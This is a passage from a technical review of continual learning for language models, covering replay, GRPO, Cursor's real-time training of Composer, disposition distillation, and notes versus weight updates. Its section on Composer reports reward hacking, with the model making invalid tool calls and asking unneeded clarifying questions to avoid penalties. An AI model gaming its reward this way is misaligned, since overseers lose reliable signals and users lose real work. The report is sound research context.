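**Repeated updates.** They then taught an 8-billion-weight model six sets of 500 facts, one after another. Half of the training material for each later set came from earlier sets, a form of replay. The table shows recall in the first of two runs, with the final column calculated from the reported retention.

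| Set | Just after learning | After all six sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 65.9% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 48.3% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 54.7% |
| 6 | 37.6% | 37.6% |

In both runs, the model kept at least 92.8% of its initial recall of every earlier set. But it learned the sixth set only about half as well as the first. Retention is a share of what the model first learned, so it can stay high even as the model learns less from each new set.

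One reason is that the cells fill up. If the next update starts from 0.23, the nearer edge is only 0.02 away, compared with 0.05 at first. But this doesn't explain most of the decline. When the researchers kept the full cells available throughout a test on a smaller model, learning still fell by half. They think the main limit is the tanh function, which is almost flat near the edge of a cell, so further training hardly moves the weight.

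To make more room, they rounded the updated weights into a new 4-bit file after the second and fourth sets, this time with new scales. Each rounding changed about a third of the codes. The 92.8% retention therefore comes from a sequence in which they replaced the released file twice, and each replacement would need approval as a new version.

**Damage to other abilities.** The same sequence lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, from 67.7% to 54.0%. Of this 13.7-point loss, 8.2 points came with the first set of facts. Scores on three other tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In an otherwise similar sequence without the cell limits, the HellaSwag score fell by 14.5 points, so the limits gave little protection against this damage.

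The main limit, which Liu and colleagues state themselves, is that the original model's test results don't apply to the updated model, because it behaves differently, even though the original file can be recovered. The rounding check also can't detect a harmful lesson, because an update containing false facts passes as easily as one containing true facts.

All of this evidence comes from one group, and most of the experiments on repeated updates were single runs. The six sets of facts were also of the same kind, and learning them is easier than learning about refunds one month and delivery the next. The group tested only facts and regards skills as the largest open question. The method might teach the assistant the 14-day period, but there is no evidence yet that it could stop the assistant from making promises it cannot keep.

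## Can a model learn from the consequences of what it does?

Nearly every method so far starts with a lesson that somebody has already put into words. The shop supplies a policy page, some example answers or a corrected fact, and the method stores it in the context or the weights. People often learn how to behave in another way. A new employee who has to phone three customers and take back a promise will probably be more careful with the fourth, even if nobody has told her the rule. (Agents that write notes after a failure also start from an outcome, but what they keep is a written rule.)

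Reinforcement learning is the closest equivalent in a language model. The model makes attempts, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. The shop still has to decide what earns a reward, but it doesn't have to write the sentences the assistant should have used. It can instead reward conversations that left staff with nothing to take back.

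### Comparing attempts in a group

A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / sd

Here A is the attempt's advantage, r is its reward, and mean and sd are the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the group's rewards.

Suppose the shop simulates a customer who pleads for a refund 20 days after delivery, and the assistant goes through the conversation eight times. Two attempts avoid an improper promise and get a reward of 1. The other six get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation as √(mean × (1 − mean)), which here is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73,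 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

Leaving out some limits on the size of the step, training then changes the weights as follows:

θ_new = θ + η Σ A_i ∇ log p_θ(y_i | x)

The gradient shows how to make attempt y_i more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the other way. Rare outcomes have the largest advantages:

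| Successes out of eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts get the same reward, none is better than the average, and the group teaches the model nothing. This is true even if all eight were terrible. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the program has to set the advantages to zero instead of dividing.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such a group silent. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a silent group is

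p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts per group, an assistant that avoids the improper promise half the time produces a silent group less than 1% of the time. If it avoids the promise 95% of the time, 66% of its groups are silent, and at 99%, 92% are. Training therefore becomes less efficient as the assistant improves, even though some conversations still go wrong. A variant called DAPO discards silent groups and samples extra ones to replace them.

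Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives more weight to tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also omits the division. In a group of two, dividing preserves only which attempt scored higher, not by how much.

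*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes a distortion that the division doesn't remove. Suppose the assistant succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts. It learns from a group of eight attempts only if at least one succeeds, and the group's average is then at least 12.5%. The formula compares the success with that average instead of the true 1%, so it underrates the success. On very easy tasks, it overrates successes.

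### Why real conversations make poor rewards

A simulated customer can send the same plea eight times, which gives a group of answers to compare, but a real customer writes once and gets one answer. The consequences may also arrive late, as when staff withdraw a promise the next day.

Ratings reflect other things besides the assistant's conduct, such as a late parcel. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) gives other examples of rewards that depend only partly on the answer. A judge model may score the same answer differently each time, and an automatic test may fail for reasons unrelated to the answer.

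Even an accurate reward doesn't show which action earned it. GRPO gives the whole attempt one advantage. If a polite, mostly correct 600-word conversation contains an improper 12-word promise, training makes all 600 words less likely. Training needs many conversations to separate the promise from the harmless sentences around it.

When the model Composer 2.5 tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the mistake barely affected its final reward, because the faulty call was one of hundreds. Cursor, the company that makes the model and a programming assistant, therefore inserted a hint at the faulty turn that listed the available tools. It then trained the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it had produced with the hint. This is self-distillation applied to a single turn, and it requires something to find the mistake first and supply the hint.

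### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains Composer on the reactions of its users. Programming is comparatively easy to simulate, because a training environment can run the same commands as a user's computer. The person who gives the instructions is much harder to simulate, and a model of that person brings errors of its own. Cursor therefore uses real sessions, in a loop with five stages:

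1. The software records how people respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. A program turns the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version, or checkpoint, through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to look for significant losses.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and users' responses to it feed the next round.

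The loop takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. This speed keeps training on-policy or nearly so. With older feedback, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh feedback, the rewards are noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error, and didn't say how many rounds of training produced the improvements.

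A small shop couldn't copy this loop. With 100 conversations a day of 2,000 tokens each, it would need almost 14 years to collect a billion tokens. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as the model works alone for hours and users judge a finished result. Clearer feedback would help the small shop too, but the shop would still have to pool its data with other shops or rely on simulated customers.

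### How Composer earned rewards without better work

Reward hacking means earning the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Cursor reported two cases. In one, Composer, which reads files and runs commands through tool calls, learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for those attempts.

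Suppose, for illustration, that a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a real attempt earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call earns 0. Training discourages failed attempts but not broken calls, so the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

The other case was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it lost reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function didn't penalise asking too many. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

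Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make hacks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will object, so each hack becomes a bug report. The argument holds if the reward captures what users want. But at the shop, the customer and the owners want different things, and a customer who receives an improper promise has no reason to object until somebody withdraws it.

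The shop's reward would therefore have to take into account what staff did later, and give credit for refunds that the assistant rightly grants. If it only penalized improper promises, the assistant could avoid every penalty by passing all customers to staff, much as Composer avoided penalties by asking questions.

### Imitating a disposition

A simpler approach would be to train the assistant to imitate examples of careful behaviour. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried this with habits such as checking one's work and admitting uncertainty. He used larger models to write 1,085 examples, then trained a LoRA adapter on them for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

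Before publishing, Sadasivan found that two apparent gains from training came from errors in the evaluation, and reported the errors. Training seemed to raise the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 15.3 points, but the test had cut answers off at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the trained model scored 28.0% and the original scored 36.0%. A 33.9-point gain on a test of whether the model recognised its own uncertainty also vanished once the judge scored both models under the same conditions.

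The training led the model to use phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told that an answer was wrong, it recovered in 7.5% of cases, down from 10.5%. Sadasivan calls this "self-correction theater". The examples shared a style while their content varied, so the style was probably easier to learn. In a test on French cooking, a larger model covered 37.9% of the required facts after training, down from 45.2%, even though the examples contained the right answers. The shop's assistant could similarly learn to write "let me check whether I can authorise that" and then promise the refund without checking.

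Sadasivan also tried to add caution without changing the weights. A small classifier read Gemma 4 E2B's internal numbers at the end of an answer and estimated whether the answer was correct, so that the system could express doubt where needed. The classifier's score was the chance that it would rank a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork. It scored 0.683 when Sadasivan trained and tested it on different parts of the same 100 questions, but 0.516 on 193 new ones. A system that relied on it would have expressed doubt almost at random. The score doesn't directly measure the model's own habits, but without the classifier, the model sounded confident in about 91% of its answers, whether they were right or wrong.

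All the models had at most 2.3 billion weights, so larger ones might do better. Sadasivan did not test training on outcomes, but regards it as the most plausible approach left for small models in fields where a program can check the result, such as programming.

### Rewards that depend on the model's own answers

Schulz's November 2026 experiment tests whether it matters that a model's rewards depend on what it does. The design comes from a 1967 study of pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end an electric shock by pressing a panel. The other, called the "yoked" dog, got the same shocks, but its panel did nothing. The next day, the dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier, while most of the yoked dogs did not.

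Schulz replaced the dogs with identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B and had them play a game of choosing A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for "B, then A" and rarely for anything else. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. By the end, the copies with control had given the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for the yoked copies. Schulz then cleared the context and the optimiser's memory, keeping only the weights, and trained both copies on a new version of the game.

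The copies with control learned faster in all eight pairs. Averaged over the early and late stages of training, they gained 4.02 points more than their twins, on a scale where 100 points is one full reward. But both reached about the same level after 16 updates. The result was similar in a model with 1.7 billion weights.

Yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards, so control had mostly helped the controlling copy without harming the yoked one. Much of this benefit came from practice, since copies that trained on the controlling copy's answers without its rewards gained almost as much.

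A second experiment removed this difference. Both twins trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. One twin's rewards always followed "B, then A", while the other's followed random plays. On a new task with three choices in a row, the first twin gained 8.67 percentage points more than the second, and it was ahead in all 16 pairs.

The advantage didn't always show in the models' current answers. On two of the four goals in the first experiment, the copies with control started behind their twins but overtook them within four updates. So a shop choosing between two models by their test scores could pick the one that needs more training for its next correction.

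Schulz suggests that noisy rewards may also slow later learning, because they depend less closely on the model's answers. The experiments compared only the extremes, so this is still a hypothesis. Any training that pushes the answers consistently in one direction might also produce the same benefit. Button games with small models are also very different from dealing with upset customers. The experiments measured how quickly a model learns the next task, not how long a learned tendency lasts.

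### How long a tendency lasts

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, offer a mathematical answer. Their agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and it keeps count of which choice the environment rewarded. Suppose it has met a situation N times in which following the rule earned the reward, and then meets it n times in which breaking the rule does. Its probability of breaking the rule is

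f = (α + n) / (α + β + N + n)

α and β are starting counts that represent the agent's initial leaning. If both are 1 and N is 100, the agent breaks the rule about 1% of the time at first. After 100 contrary experiences, the probability of breaking it is 101/202, or one half. Undoing a disposition therefore takes about as many contrary experiences as it took to form it.

The first lapse comes much sooner. The chance of breaking the rule is about 1% in the first contrary encounter, 2% in the second and 3% in the third, so after 12 encounters at least one lapse is more likely than not. With 1,000 earlier experiences, the reversal takes 1,000 contrary ones, but a first lapse is more likely than not after 37. At the shop, a short campaign that rewarded only customer satisfaction could lead the assistant to make an improper promise again long before its usual behaviour changed.

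The protection depends on memory. If an agent's disposition moves 10% of the way towards each new experience, seven contrary experiences are enough to reverse it, no matter how many earlier ones supported it.

Brennan and colleagues found the same contrast in small neural networks trained to predict which choice would earn the reward. A network that replayed its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 contrary experiences per situation. Networks without replay broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four. Networks trained instead on the rewards for their own actions, a method closer to GRPO, settled on whichever action earned a reward more often. With full replay, the contrary experiences didn't shift them at all.

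The equal-numbers result is therefore a theorem about an agent that counts, and it may not hold for a language model that learns from rewards. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test this on a language model but have not run it.

### Can a note be a disposition?

The shop could get much of the behaviour it wants by giving the assistant a standing note not to make improper promises. If the assistant reads the note in every conversation and follows it, one might say that it has acquired the disposition to avoid such promises.

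*Alignment by Socialization* gives this view some support. In its model, an agent's success depends only on how often it takes each action, and "how the probabilities are computed does not matter". For example, avoiding an improper promise benefits a customer equally whether a note or the model's weights prevented it.

An agent's tendencies can also form in a record outside any trained weights. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built a simulated agent that asks its partners for protection in different ways. The program that reads requests, the wording of the replies and the learning rule all stay fixed. The agent records how partners responded to each way of asking and uses that record to choose what to say next, so its choices come to depend on its history even though no network is retrained.

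Chen and Chen don't extend this to every assistant with stored notes. They describe one, Hermes Agent, whose notes return through the prompt and change its later responses, but they say the consequences of what the assistant does don't feed back into this history. The shop could partly make up for this by revising the note whenever staff had to withdraw a promise.

But a tendency that comes from a note disappears when the note is removed, whereas a trained one stays until further training changes it. Sadasivan calls dispositions that come from standing instructions "fragile". Brennan and colleagues, though they are indifferent to how an agent computes its choices, also cite Aristotle's view that good conduct is a disposition formed by experience, not just a rule one knows. A note also leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot make the model learn its next task faster, as rewards did in Schulz's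 experiments.

The note doesn't give the model a disposition if a disposition has to work without a reminder. The assistant as a whole can still have one if the harness always supplies the note and the behaviour holds up under pressure. The shop can check by running its difficult conversations with and without the note, using customers who plead at length in wording the note doesn't cover. If the improper promises return only when the note is gone, the disposition depends on the note, and anyone who can edit the note can change how the assistant behaves.

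## Which method suits which kind of change, and must the weights change at all?

The experiments so far used different models, tests and amounts of training, so it is hard to choose a method by comparing scores. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks, mostly with one model, Qwen3-8B. It also distinguished several ways the world can change, because a method that copes with one may fail at another.

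### One test for eight methods

GEPA and ACE leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the model's instructions. GEPA searches for a better prompt, and ACE keeps a playbook of separate entries. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and a form of self-distillation (SDFT) use example answers. GRPO trains on rewards, and SDPO trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones. Cartridges replace a document's cached context with a small set of trained keys and values. In-place TTT adjusts some weights while the model reads an input and resets them before the next one.

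Each method trains the model on K stages in a fixed order. After every stage, the researchers test the model on all the stages, including those it hasn't trained on yet. The results form the forgetting matrix R, where R_{i,j} is the accuracy on stage j after training on stages 1 to i. Row 0 holds the original model's scores.

Suppose the shop teaches its assistant about refunds, then delivery charges, then promises, and gets these invented scores:

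| | Refunds | Delivery | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| After refunds | 60 | 32 | 40 |
| After delivery | 50 | 70 | 43 |
| After promises | 45 | 60 | 75 |

Backward transfer is the average change in the score on each earlier stage between learning it and the end of the sequence:

BWT = 1/(K − 1) · Σ (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k}), for k from 1 to K − 1

The model's score on refunds fell from 60 to 45 and its score on delivery fell from 70 to 60, so backward transfer is (−15 − 10) / 2 = −12.5. A negative value means that the model got worse, on average, at tasks it had learned earlier.

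Forward transfer is the average gain on each stage before the model trained on it:

FWT = 1/(K − 1) · Σ (R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k}), for k from 2 to K

Delivery rose from 30 to 32 before training on it began, and promises rose from 40 to 43 before training on them began. Forward transfer is the average of these two gains, (2 + 3) / 2 = +2.5.

Neither measure includes how well the model first learned each stage. A model that never changed would score zero on both, which is better than the assistant's backward transfer, but it would still get only 20% on refunds. So the shop should also look at the scores just after each stage, which here are 60, 70 and 75.

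### New domains

The first sequence covered software tool use, then questions about company finances, then biology. GEPA improved quickly on finance, by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE did much the same but was slightly steadier. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above the original model's. SDPO also finished above the original on finance and biology, and both methods kept tool use at about 55–60%. Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed level or declined.

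Each task required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. Instructions tuned for biology could therefore ruin the finance score without affecting the model's ability to do the calculations. GEPA's loss is also easy to reverse, because restoring the finance prompt would restore the score. An operator who knows which task comes next can keep a prompt for each. This is harder for the shop, because a customer may ask about delivery, a refund and the price guarantee in one message.

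### Changed facts

The second sequence used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, divided into three batches with 500 training facts each. The researchers also tested the model on 50 facts that had stayed the same. A good method would replace the outdated beliefs and leave the others alone. The study uses the term "catastrophic memorizing" for a model's failure to replace outdated beliefs, as when the shop's assistant would still answer "30 days" after training on the new policy.

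GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 out of 1 on the third batch, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO beat the original model on the changed facts by 1.6 points on average, and by 6.2 points on the second batch, without a matching loss on the unchanged ones.

These differences are less certain than they look. GEPA's loss on the 50 unchanged facts was only three questions. GEPA also chose its prompts by their scores on validation facts that had changed, which may have inflated its results. Many of the "changes" were only new formatting or reordered lists. In one case, the expected answer for São Paulo's twin city was Buenos Aires, although a city can have many twins.

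The researchers therefore repeated the test on cleaner data. They kept only kinds of fact with a single clear answer, had a language model reject cosmetic edits, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. Most of the damage to unchanged facts disappeared, including the damage from SDFT. SFT and SDFT still failed to learn the new facts, while SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 on the last batch, compared with 0.17 for the original model. The cleaner test supports the idea that some training leaves old beliefs in place, but not that it damages the beliefs around them.

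Too little training may explain much of the failure. Each fact appeared in only one training example, and the model received only about 16 weight updates per batch of 500 facts. O'Neill and colleagues, who had more success, used 24 varied examples for each fact.

### Slow drift

The third sequence kept the task the same while the data changed. The model read American companies' annual reports to the regulator and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and after each year the researchers tested it on past and future years. Some patterns in how companies describe risk may last, while others stop predicting share prices when the market changes, as it did with Covid.

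The original model was right about half the time. SDFT stayed near 50% on past years, but its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. Cartridges scored between 55% and 58% on both. GRPO got worse on both, probably because a share price can fall for reasons unrelated to the report, so its rewards often favoured the wrong answer. ACE did better on past years but failed on future ones. GEPA filled its prompt with general advice on financial analysis, which didn't help with future years either.

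SDFT's 62% is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one future year, with 50 test reports, was left by the end of the sequence. SDFT predicted about 31 of them correctly, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Cartridges had an advantage, because the researchers built each new one from all the reports so far, whereas SDFT, GRPO and the prompt methods received only the current year's.

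GRPO's failure is easier to believe because noisy rewards cause trouble in other settings too. The shop's customer ratings would be noisy in the same way as share prices.

### Changes the agent makes itself

In the last test, an agent worked in a copy of Gmail, where each action changed the situation it faced next. It might have to create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to a particular email. A program checked the state of the application after each step, and a chain of steps counted as a success only if all of them were right.

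The researchers tried only two methods, each on a different model. With an ACE playbook, Qwen3-32B completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. The researchers had no separate set of test chains, so part of the gain may have come from practice on the same chains. The smaller Qwen3-8B completed no chain longer than one step until the researchers trained an adapter on successful attempts by larger models. It then completed 60.0% of one-step chains, 40.0% of three-step, 20.0% of five-step and 6.7% of ten-step.

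*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* attributes the decline to the growing record of past actions, which makes the relevant details harder to use. A constant error rate may be a simpler explanation. If the trained model got each step right about three times in four, independently of the others, it would complete 42% of three-step chains, 24% of five-step chains and 6% of ten-step chains. These figures are close to the measured ones, so later steps may be no harder than earlier ones for this model. A long task at the shop could likewise fail through ordinary unreliability, even if the assistant had forgotten nothing.

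### What the comparison leaves out

All the main results come from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, trained on 500 examples per stage. SFT also used smaller steps than the other training methods because larger ones made the model collapse. Its flat scores may only mean that it hardly trained the model.

The Berkeley versions of two methods, self-distillation (SDFT) and SDPO, differ from the originals. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version of SDFT, the teacher is the same model with a worked example in its context. In the Berkeley version, the teacher is the model from the previous stage, which pulls the student back towards its earlier answers. This may explain why SDFT did well at keeping skills and badly at replacing facts. SDPO became a form of preference training, with pairs of better and worse answers, so neither method's scores are a fair test of the original.

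The Berkeley study's most important omission for the shop is retrieval. The study concludes that prompt-based methods are not enough in most of its settings, but GEPA and ACE both put what they learn into text that stays in the prompt. A harness that looks up the refund page when a customer asks about refunds doesn't have to fit every lesson into one prompt. Thede and colleagues found that retrieval did best on real changes to Wikidata, so the Berkeley results are not a reason to train the refund period into the weights.

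### The methods and the four requirements

The next table combines these results with the earlier experiments. "Readable" means that a reviewer can see the lesson by reading the stored update.

| Method | Durable | Selective | Revisable | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with retrieval | Yes, when the harness finds the note | Usually, but a memory can lower scores on unrelated questions | Yes, if someone also changes whatever was derived from the note | Yes |
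| Rewritten instructions (GEPA, ACE) | Weak when a new domain follows | Mixed | Yes, by restoring or editing the text | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Depends heavily on the variety of examples | Often weak | Only with saved weights or more training | Only the examples |
| Self-distillation | Good for skills, mixed for facts | Usually better than supervised fine-tuning | Only with saved weights or more training | Only the examples and answers |
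| Training on rewards | Little evidence over long periods, and poor with noisy rewards | Fairly good | Only with saved weights or more training | Only the reward rule and recorded attempts |
| Knowledge editing | Ranges from hundreds of edits to many thousands | Often weak after many edits | Difficult once other edits follow | The request, but not the new weights |
| Separate adapters and cartridges | Yes, while loaded | Varies, and cartridges can interfere with one another | Easy to remove, but a correction needs retraining | No |

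Notes are the best choice for the refund period because it is a short fact that the owners may change again in the spring. It is harder to choose a method for the promises. A note about them is easy to correct but won't always work, and no experiment has shown that this kind of restraint lasts when it is trained into a model.

### Are better notes and longer contexts enough?

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that large companies hadn't rebuilt their work around language models because the models lack basic abilities that workers have, chiefly continual learning. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for the podcast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that developers' own behaviour shows the problem. They pay to train models in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which would make little sense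 if a model that learns like a person were close.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He described learning in context as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than people's learning on the job, but still real, noting that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought that broad training and learning in context might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would in any case produce trillions of dollars in revenue. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning itself, meaning a single model that learns on the job, within a year or two. One route he mentioned was lengthening the context, which he considers an engineering problem.

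Patel and Amodei used video editing and programming as test cases. Patel's video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. A language model might choose clips at a seven-out-of-ten level, but he couldn't help it improve the way he would help an employee. Amodei said that programming assistants keep improving without learning on the job. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the existing code serves as an external memory. Amodei answered that, in that case, the model gets what it needs by reading the code into its context, and so learns at once what might take a new employee six months.

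The shop is in between, because its policies are on paper but the reasons why staff withdraw a promise may exist only in their heads. A longer context can't supply those reasons if nobody has recorded them. If the harness stores each conversation together with what staff did afterwards, more of the job becomes available as text, and Amodei's argument gets stronger.

A longer context window doesn't guarantee that a model uses the text in it well. In the Gmail test without any learning, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a million-token window, completed 7% of three-step chains, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with a 128,000-token window, completed 30%. Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model, so the gap may reflect general ability, but its larger window wasn't enough to close the gap. In the interview, Amodei said one possible reason models use long contexts poorly is that developers may train them on shorter contexts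 than they later offer customers.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a more modest case than Amodei's. It separates the information a job requires from the general ability to reason. Notes supply the information, and the next release supplies more ability. The new model takes over the old one's notes and tidies them. The paper also raises a practical objection to training separate weights for each customer. The customer would have to repeat the training with every new release, and the provider would lose the savings from running many customers' requests through the same weights.

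Patel still doesn't think an AI system could do a whole job as well as a person by having models leave each other files of notes. In August 2026, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compared this method to a line of saxophone students. The first student tries to play and writes down what she learned. The next, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries in turn.

The analogy fits best where a model lacks the skill it needs. Qwen3-8B completed none of the longer Gmail chains until its weights changed, and nobody showed that notes could have achieved the same result. But it learned from the successes of larger models, which is more like being taught than learning on the job. Qwen3-32B could already do some of the work, and notes improved its performance. An assistant that can already decline a request politely is more like Qwen3-32B.

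### The argument that understanding has to be in the weights

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, objects to treating continual learning as a problem of lost information. His examples of real learning are people and programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself board games by playing against itself. Both discover strategies that nobody showed them and build on those discoveries. AlphaZero's weights change each time it learns something.

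Suppose a developer trains a transformer to imitate another program's moves while that program learns a game over a million rounds, and then freezes the transformer. Byrnes expects the frozen transformer to reproduce the kinds of play in its training data. To keep improving as the other program would, it would have to run that program's learning process in its temporary calculations, because its weights are fixed. He says an ideal computer with no limits could do this, but he doesn't believe a real transformer could over millions of steps.

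Byrnes also proposes removing everything about linear algebra from a model's training data, then putting the textbooks in its context and asking it hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail. The concepts in linear algebra depend on one another, and eigenvectors make no sense without matrices and matrix multiplication. For every token, the model starts again at its first layer and has to work everything out in a limited number of layers. A student with the same books has an advantage because her brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week makes sense in the third.

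A commenter on the post replied that a model can write down what its later layers worked out for its early layers to read when they process the next token, so a long written chain of reasoning can contain far more steps than the model has layers. Byrnes answered that such notes only add pages to the textbook, and the model still has to understand them from scratch each time. The commenter thought that training with rewards might teach a model to write explanations it could take in quickly, but agreed that today's models are bad at this.

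As of March, nobody had run the experiment, and the Berkeley comparison can't replace it. Qwen3-8B's training data certainly included finance, biology and email, so none of the tests required a whole new field of concepts. Byrnes's argument also has little relevance to the refund period, which uses only ideas the model already has. He accepts that a model can imitate someone who has spent a month on introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that its training data covers well. The dispute matters most for research that goes beyond existing concepts.

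Some researchers have founded companies on the view that weights should keep changing. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders of Oak Lab argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so what an agent has learned always needs updating. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of Engram, one of whom led the work on sparse memory layers, say they want to train a team's knowledge into the weights, so that a model knows a company the way an employee of several years does. Both pairs have a commercial interest in being right. The published tests on language models don't show a cure yet. SCoL trains a model to choose where to store each update, but after a sequence of 100 passages the model still scored below the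 unchanged one.

### Fast notes and slow weights

Dorovatas and colleagues want to combine the two kinds of learning. They propose a system with a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for past experience. During use, the core stays fixed and the system learns by storing and retrieving memories. Occasionally, once enough experience has built up, the system replays those memories and trains the general lessons into the core. They argue that a permanently frozen core can't adapt to fundamental changes in its data or its users' needs, while frequent training makes it forget what it learned earlier.

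Their paper is a position paper, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, trained the context and the weights together. The context was updated using written feedback and held the details of each task, which left less for the weights to learn. Compared with reinforcement learning on the weights alone, the combined method needed as little as a third of the training examples on reasoning tasks and reached higher scores. The outputs also stayed closer to the original model's, with up to 70% less KL divergence, and the model forgot less and learned the next task better.

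The "up to" figures are best cases, but the pattern agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' findings on KL divergence and forgetting. It also suggests that notes and training can work together, because good notes can reduce how much the weights have to change.

The shop could keep the refund period in a note indefinitely. The lesson about promises could also start as a note, while the harness collected difficult conversations and how staff handled them. If the assistant still gave in too often after a few months, the shop could train an adapter on those cases and test it on new customers. The shop would have to repeat the training when it moved to a new model, but it could reuse the conversations and tests.

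## Can a lesson be taken back?

Some of the assistant's lessons will turn out to be mistakes. Suppose a member of staff misreads a special offer and teaches the assistant that the refund period is 60 days. In the same week, a customer mentions that she is returning a dress because of an operation, and later asks the shop to forget it. The owners can do four things with a lesson they no longer want:

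- Correct it, by putting the right lesson in its place.
- Withdraw it, so that it no longer affects the assistant's answers.
- Restore an earlier version of the assistant, which also undoes everything it has learned since.
- Prove that the lesson is gone, so that nobody could get it out of the system.

A note reading "14 days, not 60" would correct the refund period, although it still contains the wrong number. An instruction not to mention the customer's operation would repeat the information she wants removed. Withdrawing the original note may not be enough either if a backup still contains it.

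### What survives when someone deletes a note

Deleting a note takes one command, but by the time someone runs it, the harness may have summarised the conversation about the dress, drawn a general lesson from that week's summaries and copied the lesson to another branch's assistant. Any of these texts could still mention the operation.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows the problem in commercial assistants. In one example, a user deleted a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it, but the fact was still in the chat history and Copilot referred to it in a later answer. In Gemini, deleting the user's messages left replies that revealed their contents. These are single conversations, so they don't show how often this happens.

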